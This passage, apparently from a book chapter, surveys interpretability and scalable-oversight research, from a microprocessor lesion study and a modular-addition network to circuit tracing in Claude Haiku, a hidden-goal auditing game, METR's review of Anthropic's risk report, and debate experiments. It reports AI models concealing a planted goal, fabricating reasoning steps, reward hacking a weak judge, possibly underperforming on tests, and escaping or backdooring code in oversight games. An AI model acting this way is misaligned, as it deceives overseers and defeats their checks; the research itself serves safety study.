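The adversary exposed KataGo's weakness but not the reason for it. Interpretability researchers look for explanations inside the network, but they rarely have a correct answer to check them against. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience's standard methods on a microprocessor, which engineers already understood completely.

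### A chip with every signal visible

They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's home game console. A group called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and mapped the connections between its roughly 3,500 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. The map was accurate enough to build a simulator that reproduces the voltage on every wire and runs the original games.

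Jonas and Kording could record every signal and interfere with any part, which nobody can do with a human brain. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were behaviors of an animal.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording ran a similar test on the chip, jamming each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checking whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 transistors. It stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200, and only one game for 186.

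None of those 186 transistors is specific to Donkey Kong. They belong to small circuits, such as ones that add two digits, which any program may use. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that uses a certain instruction while starting up. Breaking a transistor that the instruction needs will stop only Donkey Kong of the three, but it would also stop any other program that used the instruction. Testing three other games would have produced a different list of transistors that stop only one game.

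Other methods misled in similar ways. Some transistors' switching rates varied with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show directly helped set that brightness. A statistical method for finding which regions influence each other got some connections right and missed others. Another method summarized the activity of all the transistors and found patterns that matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the design, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip performs operations such as addition.

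Students of electrical engineering learn a much better explanation, in which the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. None of the methods produced this explanation, even with complete data. Jonas and Kording write that if they had known from the start that processors contain adders, they could have searched for them. This supports the pessimists' premise that low-level data can rule out explanations but does little to suggest the right one.

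The experiment was also harder than it had to be. Jonas and Kording simulated only about ten seconds of each game, while it was starting up, and ran no programs of their own on the chip. They say they would have learned far more from damaging transistors if they had also controlled exactly which code the chip was running. They could have had the chip repeat a single addition, for example, and looked for the parts that addition needs. People who study neural networks can run this kind of test because they can choose both the input and the task.

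### A network that adds by turning

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network whose only task was addition modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs (113 × 113).

The network soon got the training pairs right but did badly on pairs left out of training, as if it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly to almost 100 percent. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking". The network had evidently learned a general method, but nobody knew what it was.

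One of the researchers, Tom Lieberum, noticed that the values inside a small network of this kind rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. Nanda then worked out that the network uses these waves to place the inputs around a circle and add them by combining angles.

A clock face works the same way, with 12 numbers spaced 30 degrees apart. To add 4 and 11, turn 120 degrees and then another 330. The total is 450 degrees, which points in the same direction as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock, and 4 + 11 is indeed 3 modulo 12. The network has no built-in operation for adding angles. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which give a point's position on the circle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

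cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x × cos y + cos x × sin y

The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5 and its sine is 0.866. The cosine of 330 degrees is 0.866 and its sine is −0.5. So the cosine of the sum is (−0.5 × 0.866) − (0.866 × −0.5) = 0, and the sine is (0.866 × 0.866) + (−0.5 × −0.5) = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees.

To turn this point into an answer, the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the point, then picks the one with the highest score. If the point is at 3 on the clock face, 3 scores 1, its neighbors 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

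On a circle of 113 numbers, neighbors are about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbors 0.998. The network avoids near ties by using five circles. Adding 1 moves the point 14 places around one circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places around the others. An answer that is 8 too high nearly ties on the first circle, because 8 × 14 = 112 places is almost a full turn, but it scores low on two of the others. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

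Nobody had designed the method, so the researchers had no blueprint to check their explanation against and tested it by changing the network instead. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 each closely followed a formula for a single circle. When the researchers replaced those neurons' outputs with the formula's values, accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five circles made the network's error much larger, while removing every other wave pattern from its output reduced the error by 70 percent. The network was therefore carrying out the general method in their explanation imperfectly, because some of the patterns they removed had interfered with it.

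These tests are much stronger evidence than a list of transistors that Donkey Kong can't run without, because the explanation implied in advance which parts should matter and which shouldn't, and the tests could have shown it was wrong.

The analysis also showed that the circles began to form after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before accuracy on new pairs improved. Testing from outside would have missed this. Accuracy improved suddenly as training removed the memorized answers, but Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when such a jump would come.

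In terms of the five levels, this is a clear success at explaining why an artifact works, but conditions were unusually good. The researchers could test every possible input. They found the explanation because they could recognize waves in the data, and the mathematics of waves was two centuries old. The network was also no more capable than its analysts, who could all do the additions themselves, although few would have thought to use cosines. Even so, analyzing this small network took a lot of manual work.

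Researchers can't assume that the next network works the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work showing that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the wave method is specific to that task. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a very different network, one that adds numbers given as images and outputs the answer as an image.

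### Features in a language model

A language model does so many things that nobody can test every input or guess one formula for the whole network. Researchers instead try to explain one response at a time. To do this, they first need better units of analysis than neurons, which usually respond to several unrelated things.

Suppose a tiny network has two neurons and represents three concepts. "Texas" adds 3 to the first neuron and 1 to the second, "capital city" adds 1 and 3, and "question" subtracts 1 and 2. If both neurons read 4, the two numbers together match "Texas" plus "capital city" (3 + 1 and 1 + 3), though neither means much by itself. No single concept or other pair produces that reading at any strength.

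A list of such patterns is called a sparse dictionary, and each entry is a feature. Researchers don't know the entries in advance, so they use a sparse autoencoder or a similar network to find them. Then they look at the passages where a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Texas".

A dictionary shows which concepts are present but not how they lead to an answer. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described a way to connect them:

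1. Train a dictionary to imitate what the neurons in each layer do, so that features take over the neurons' work. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the largest dictionary had 30 million features.
2. Put the features in place of the neurons. The result, called a replacement model, is easier to read than the original but often gives different answers.
3. Choose one prompt and add corrections wherever the replacement model's internal numbers differ from the original's. Its output on that prompt then matches exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections.
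4. Calculate how much each active feature adds to or subtracts from each later one. This gives a map of influences called an attribution graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt.
5. Remove the parts that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other items in the graph while losing about 20 percent of the behavior it explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand.
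6. Go back to the original model, suppress or swap some features, and see whether it responds as the map predicts.

The last step is essential because a replacement model can reach the same answer by a different route. In a small test model, the best replacement model predicted the same next word or piece of a word as the original only 50 percent of the time, on prompts that left out the easiest cases.

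### What the maps revealed

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. They had it complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. It might have memorized a similar sentence or worked out the state first. The map showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features led to Austin. It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

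To test this, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that Haiku had used the state as an intermediate step, since changing only the state changed the answer to the new state's capital.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before it starts a line, although they had guessed that it would choose the rhyme when it reached the end. Asked to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written the first word of the new line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such early features in only about half the poems they examined.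 In the others, the dictionary may have missed them, or Haiku may not have planned ahead.

Some results bear on whether people can trust a model's written reasoning. In one case, Haiku started with a target answer and worked backward, making up an intermediate result that would lead to it. A reader who saw only the written steps would have thought the calculation produced the answer.

These examples are the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so the one-quarter figure doesn't measure how much of Haiku people understand.

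Attribution graphs also leave out an important part of the network. Language models use a mechanism called attention to move information from one word to another. The graphs include the information that moves, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a made-up organization, the National Digital Analytics Group. Given the first letter of its acronym, their model correctly added "DAG", but "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affected where the model directed its attention, which the graph can't show.

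*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, May 2025) announced free software that lets other researchers make these graphs for models with public weights, and described the graphs as partly revealing a model's steps. Researchers still have not fully explained any large model, and they disagree about whether to aim for that.

### A goal that other researchers had hidden

Overseers often want to know whether a model has a goal it isn't disclosing, which is a narrower question than how the model works. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted such a goal in a model and tested whether people could find it.

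Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second program that scores the first one's answers. Reward models have biases, and a language model can get higher scores by exploiting them. Marks and colleagues gave documents about a fictional study that listed such biases to a version of Haiku. One document might explain that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the listed biases. They also penalized it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal its motives when asked.

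Lindsey and colleagues report that the model also began to exploit biases it had only read about. For instance, the documents said that reward models favor poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. The model wrote more and more of these verses, although nobody had trained it to. It had acquired the general goal of pleasing reward models, which is harder to discover than a fixed list of habits.

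Four teams who didn't know the goal then had a few days to find it. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. They searched the training documents, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious features. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and failed.

This is an encouraging result for analysts with full access, but the game was easier than a real audit. The teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents that openly described the biases, so a team that found those documents had most of the answer. If a model acquired a goal by accident, its developers would probably have no such documents. The comparison also can't show how much looking inside the network helped, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data.

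Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model with circuit tracing, this time knowing its goal. They found a feature for the biases in the fictional study and gave the model 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active for all 100 when the text was formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, but for only one when it wasn't. The model was representing the biases throughout its conversations, even when they were irrelevant to the question.

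The researchers then suppressed this feature and several related ones. The chance that the model would start a verse about its own poem fell from about 48 percent to 12 percent. In another test, a user had asked for a list of top law schools. The share of the model's continuations that told the user to call the emergency services after seeing a crime fell from 42 percent to 6 percent, and the share that encouraged the user to vote fell from 56 percent to zero. The study had listed both behaviors as biases.

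When the user asked for the best soup ingredient, however, the bias features contributed only weakly to the answer "chocolate". Training had also created a separate habit of mentioning chocolate whenever recipes came up. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so an analyst who ran only that test might have thought the hidden goal fully explained the answer.

AuditBench, a larger collection of test cases, followed in 2026. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country or flattery of its users, that the model doesn't disclose when asked. Its designers found that audits succeeded more often on models that had learned the behavior from documents than on those that had learned it from examples. This gives some reason to think that the three winning teams benefited from how Marks and colleagues planted the hidden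 goal.

### An outside review of a real system

When an audit of a real system ends, nobody can mark its conclusions right or wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. A blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

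Anthropic's argument has eight main claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behavior without Anthropic knowing. In support, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models and with training designed to cause problems, the details of how it trained these models, and tests of their behavior. It is less confident about its safeguards, which it judges only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

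METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but they ran no tests of their own, which put them in a weaker position than any of the four teams in the auditing game. Anthropic had the right to cut passages from the review or block its publication, but did neither.

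Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

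That choice makes sense given what people can currently learn about a network. As Nanda pointed out, it is very hard to show that something is absent from a network, and a dangerous aim might appear only in situations nobody has tested. It is easier to show that a model can't carry out a complicated attack without getting caught, because analysts can set it similar tasks and watch it fail. A model might fail on purpose, and Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Still, a model has to be fairly capable to consistently hide its abilities across many tests.

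But the argument that a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable. In November METR published two more studies, both about AI systems that speed up AI research, and Anthropic gave it much more access for these. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, even with the greater access, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. Readers can't easily judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most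 of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

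## Whether instruments and AI assistants make up for weaker analysts

Better instruments might help analysts in METR's position reach firmer conclusions, and some researchers hope AI systems can serve as instruments. An older case shows what an instrument adds when the analysts already know the science.

### The Antikythera mechanism

In 1901, divers recovered the Antikythera mechanism from a shipwreck off a Greek island. It was a hand-cranked bronze calculator, about two thousand years old, that predicted events in the sky. Only a third of it survives, in 82 fragments, and one corroded lump contains 27 of the 30 remaining gears. Anyone with an intact mechanism could have turned the handle and counted the gears' teeth.

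The German philologist Albert Rehm worked out in 1905–06 that the Antikythera mechanism was a planetarium. According to *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Higgon and colleagues, 2021), he correctly imagined a display with rings for the planets, but his gearing was completely wrong because he could see so little of the device. In 1974 the historian Derek de Solla Price suggested that gears for the planets had been lost, but he didn't try to reconstruct them. Michael Wright, a museum curator in London, built the first workable version of the planetary display around 2002.

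Ordinary X-ray images of the Antikythera mechanism show all the gears on top of each other. In 2005 a team used X-ray tomography, which combines images from many angles to show one thin slice at a time. The results, published in 2006, largely explained the back of the machine, which predicted eclipses and used a pin sliding in a slot to reproduce the Moon's changing speed. The scans also revealed thousands of tiny letters inside the fragments, including part of a user manual.

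The front took much longer. It was 2016 before researchers reported two unexpected numbers in the scanned text, 462 in the passage on Venus and 442 in the one on Saturn. They concluded that the designer had used 289 cycles of Venus in 462 years, where a cycle is the time Venus takes to return to the same position relative to the Sun. Babylonian astronomers had a simpler figure of 5 cycles in 8 years, but a machine that used it would be off by about a twentieth of a cycle after a century. They also had an accurate figure of 720 cycles in 1,151 years, but this would have required a gear with 1,151 teeth because 1,151 is prime. The ratio 289/462 is almost exactly equal to 720/1,151, and small gears can produce it, because 51/44 × 34/63 = 289/462. One surviving fragment contains a gear with 63 teeth.

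Freeth and colleagues used this reasoning to fill in the missing numbers for the other planets, and proposed a complete model with 69 gears. They found that the surviving evidence left them few options. But no gears survive for the Sun, Mars, Jupiter or Saturn, and they added one pointer without direct physical evidence for it. They say they can't claim the model is a replica. Researchers also disagree about the calendar ring. The model uses the 365-day Egyptian year, but in 2024 two University of Glasgow scientists calculated from the spacing of the surviving holes that the ring probably had 354 or 355 holes, which would fit a lunar year.

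So analysts who knew far more than the designer needed more than a century, and still have only a plausible model of the front. The scanner showed them hidden parts, but they had to notice the numbers and understand why a gear maker would want them. They could trust the scanner because anyone can test one on an object of known shape. An AI assistant is harder to trust because it gives opinions as well as data, and a wrong opinion can be persuasive.

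### Judges with AI help

In scalable oversight, a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller AI model, uses help from AI to assess a stronger system. One of the best-known methods is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides which is right.

The method depends on lies being easier to expose than to defend. Suppose one system claims that a 900-page contract never lets the supplier raise prices. The judge doesn't have time to read it all, but if the opponent points to a clause on page 614, the judge only has to read that page. If the opponent can't find a clause that allows price increases, that is some evidence for the claim, provided the opponent is good at finding such clauses and wants to win.

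Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles ordinary use of AI, where a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

### Rating overseers like chess players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. They measured each language model's general strength by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They then had the models play four games against each other, and used the results to give each model separate Elo ratings as an overseer and as an opponent. From the trends, they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system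 400 points stronger in general:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9 percent. The success rate is much higher in Debate than in the other games, partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

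These estimates already allow the overseer to work in stages, with a weak model checking a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. In one of Engels and colleagues' examples, the final system is 500 points stronger than the first overseer, but the game gives overseers a 200-point advantage. With one stage, the overseer is effectively 300 points behind and succeeds about 15 percent of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(300/400))). With two stages, each overseer faces a system 250 points stronger, so it is effectively 50 points behind and succeeds 43 percent of the time. Both stages must succeed, which happens about 18 percent of the time (0.43 × 0.43). With three stages, each succeeds 55 percent of the time, but all three succeed only 16 percent of the time.

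The table is a rough guide at best. The tested models differed by at most 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap hold only if the trends continue. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest models didn't do significantly better than 50 percent against the weakest overseers. Stronger models were more likely to write a faulty program that worked as intended, but they didn't hide the faults any better. The models date from early 2025 or before, and researchers told them to deceive, so the results may not apply to a current system that deceives for its own reasons.

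### People checking AI work

Experiments show that people miss a lot without an independent assistant. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the faulty code passed the tests provided, participants fixed it in only 28 percent of tasks. After seeing their results, they tried new tasks, and the figure rose to 51 percent. In 79 percent of the tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

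AI advice can help, but sometimes people would do better to accept the AI's answer without question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could question an AI model whose own answers were right 75 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, still below the model's own. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better on the questions it got wrong, but not significantly better overall. In a second study, people who checked AI answers by searching online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

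Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. An earlier study had found that people with an AI model could outperform both the model alone and people alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data, they found signs that participants had answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy no longer beats the model alone once the model can answer every question its user can.

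Debate did better in an experiment reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent after they read a debate, while consultancy didn't help. They started below 50 percent because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Even after a debate, the judges were only moderately better than chance. Accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent for groups whose members voted, with confident votes counting for more.

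People seem to do better on narrower questions. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (July 2026), reviewers used an AI assistant to check each legal requirement in court cases separately. For most requirements, people with the assistant did better than the assistant alone. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some.

### When the judge is a weaker AI model

People are too slow to check everything that AI systems produce, so developers also use AI models as judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. On a 100-point measure of how well the judge recognized both right and wrong answers, the critic added 7 to 16 points in three pairs and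 nothing in the other two.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the judge tended to repeat the critic's objection without testing it. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the conditions make sense, because a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to add, and without checking, the judge is only relying on another model's answer.

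A judge can also become less reliable as the system it judges learns its weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on math problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answers. The rewards kept rising after the model's accuracy had begun to fall. The researchers then added a critic and rewarded it for persuading the judge to reject answers. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's peak accuracy rose slightly, from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. But in early trials, the critic learned to win by writing at great length, because the judge favored long arguments, so the researchers had to limit the number of words.

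The best format may depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers settle their differences step by step instead of debating. The weakest judges did 6.3 percent better this way than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3 percent worse.

### Who checks the assistant?

If people can't judge a system's work, they may not be able to judge an AI assistant's opinion of it either. They could ask a second assistant to check the first, but then someone would have to check the second. Leike, who supports this kind of oversight, acknowledges the problem. An assistant might report a bug in a large program and offer as proof a test case so complicated that people need another assistant to check it.

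Some researchers already use AI to check the work of other AI. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *More Effort or a Different Model?*, studied how AI systems review code. In one part of the study, one Claude model drafted the reference answers and another checked them. The two models then scored the reviews, and no person checked the scores. Scientists can find it hard to check AI reviews of research papers on their own. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) quotes one who used Claude Code to check an AI reviewer's comment, and another who thought the AI was right but couldn't be certain without reading all the code.

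Checking the assistant's work also takes time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a trial at Meta in which an AI tool suggested changes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers felt they had to check these suggestions as well as their colleagues' code, so reviews took longer. Meta solved this by hiding the suggestions from reviewers unless they chose to look.

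Each assistant may need to be only slightly stronger than its judge. Leike suggests training an assistant on tasks that people can judge unaided, then using it to help them judge harder ones. Engels and colleagues' calculations support this approach when the task strongly favors the overseer. In some of their cases, working in stages raises the chance of success from about 5 to about 95 percent. But extra stages only add chances to fail if the task favors the system being overseen, and nobody knows which side the task of overseeing a real system would favor. The calculations also treat the stages as independent, although a bad assistant that passed one check could then approve another bad system.

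Other researchers propose using several assistants that check each other. This works only if the assistants make different mistakes, as with the combined safety checks that Nanda recommends. Carro and colleagues tested panels of seven AI judges that discussed a debate before answering. Accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent in panels of different models and fell from 51 to 48 percent in panels of copies of one model, though the fall was small enough to be chance. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up correct answers about twice as often as wrong ones, while in the mixed panels they gave up wrong answers more often.

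Different models can still miss the same errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives examples of code that is wrong only because it breaks a convention of its field, such as dividing an annual insurance premium by 365 even in leap years. A reviewer who doesn't know the convention has no reason to object, and adding a second reviewer who also doesn't know it won't help. Very capable assistants might also cooperate to deceive the judge.

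The most convincing reply is that an assistant can reduce a hard question to points that a person can check. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used data-transfer program curl, said in February 2026 that its developers had fixed more than a hundred problems found by AI tools. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), he added that the tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix". The developers could examine each reported problem themselves, so they didn't have to trust the tools. Mathematicians who used AI to write explanations of the Riemann proof were in an even better position, since Lean had already certified the result.

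A report that nothing is wrong, whether from an AI assistant or an interpretability tool, is much harder to reduce in this way. The curl developers could confirm a hundred bugs without learning how many the tools had missed.

Leike proposes a way to measure how much an assistant misses. Researchers take real answers and add a subtle flaw to some of them. They show people either the original or the flawed version, with or without the assistant, and count how many flaws people find. In an early trial, people found more flaws in summaries when they had AI-written critiques. This resembles testing a scanner on an object of known shape, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that a more capable designer would make. An audience member at Leike's talk added that an assistant might learn to recognize the signs that someone had altered an answer, and do well on the test without understanding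 what was wrong.
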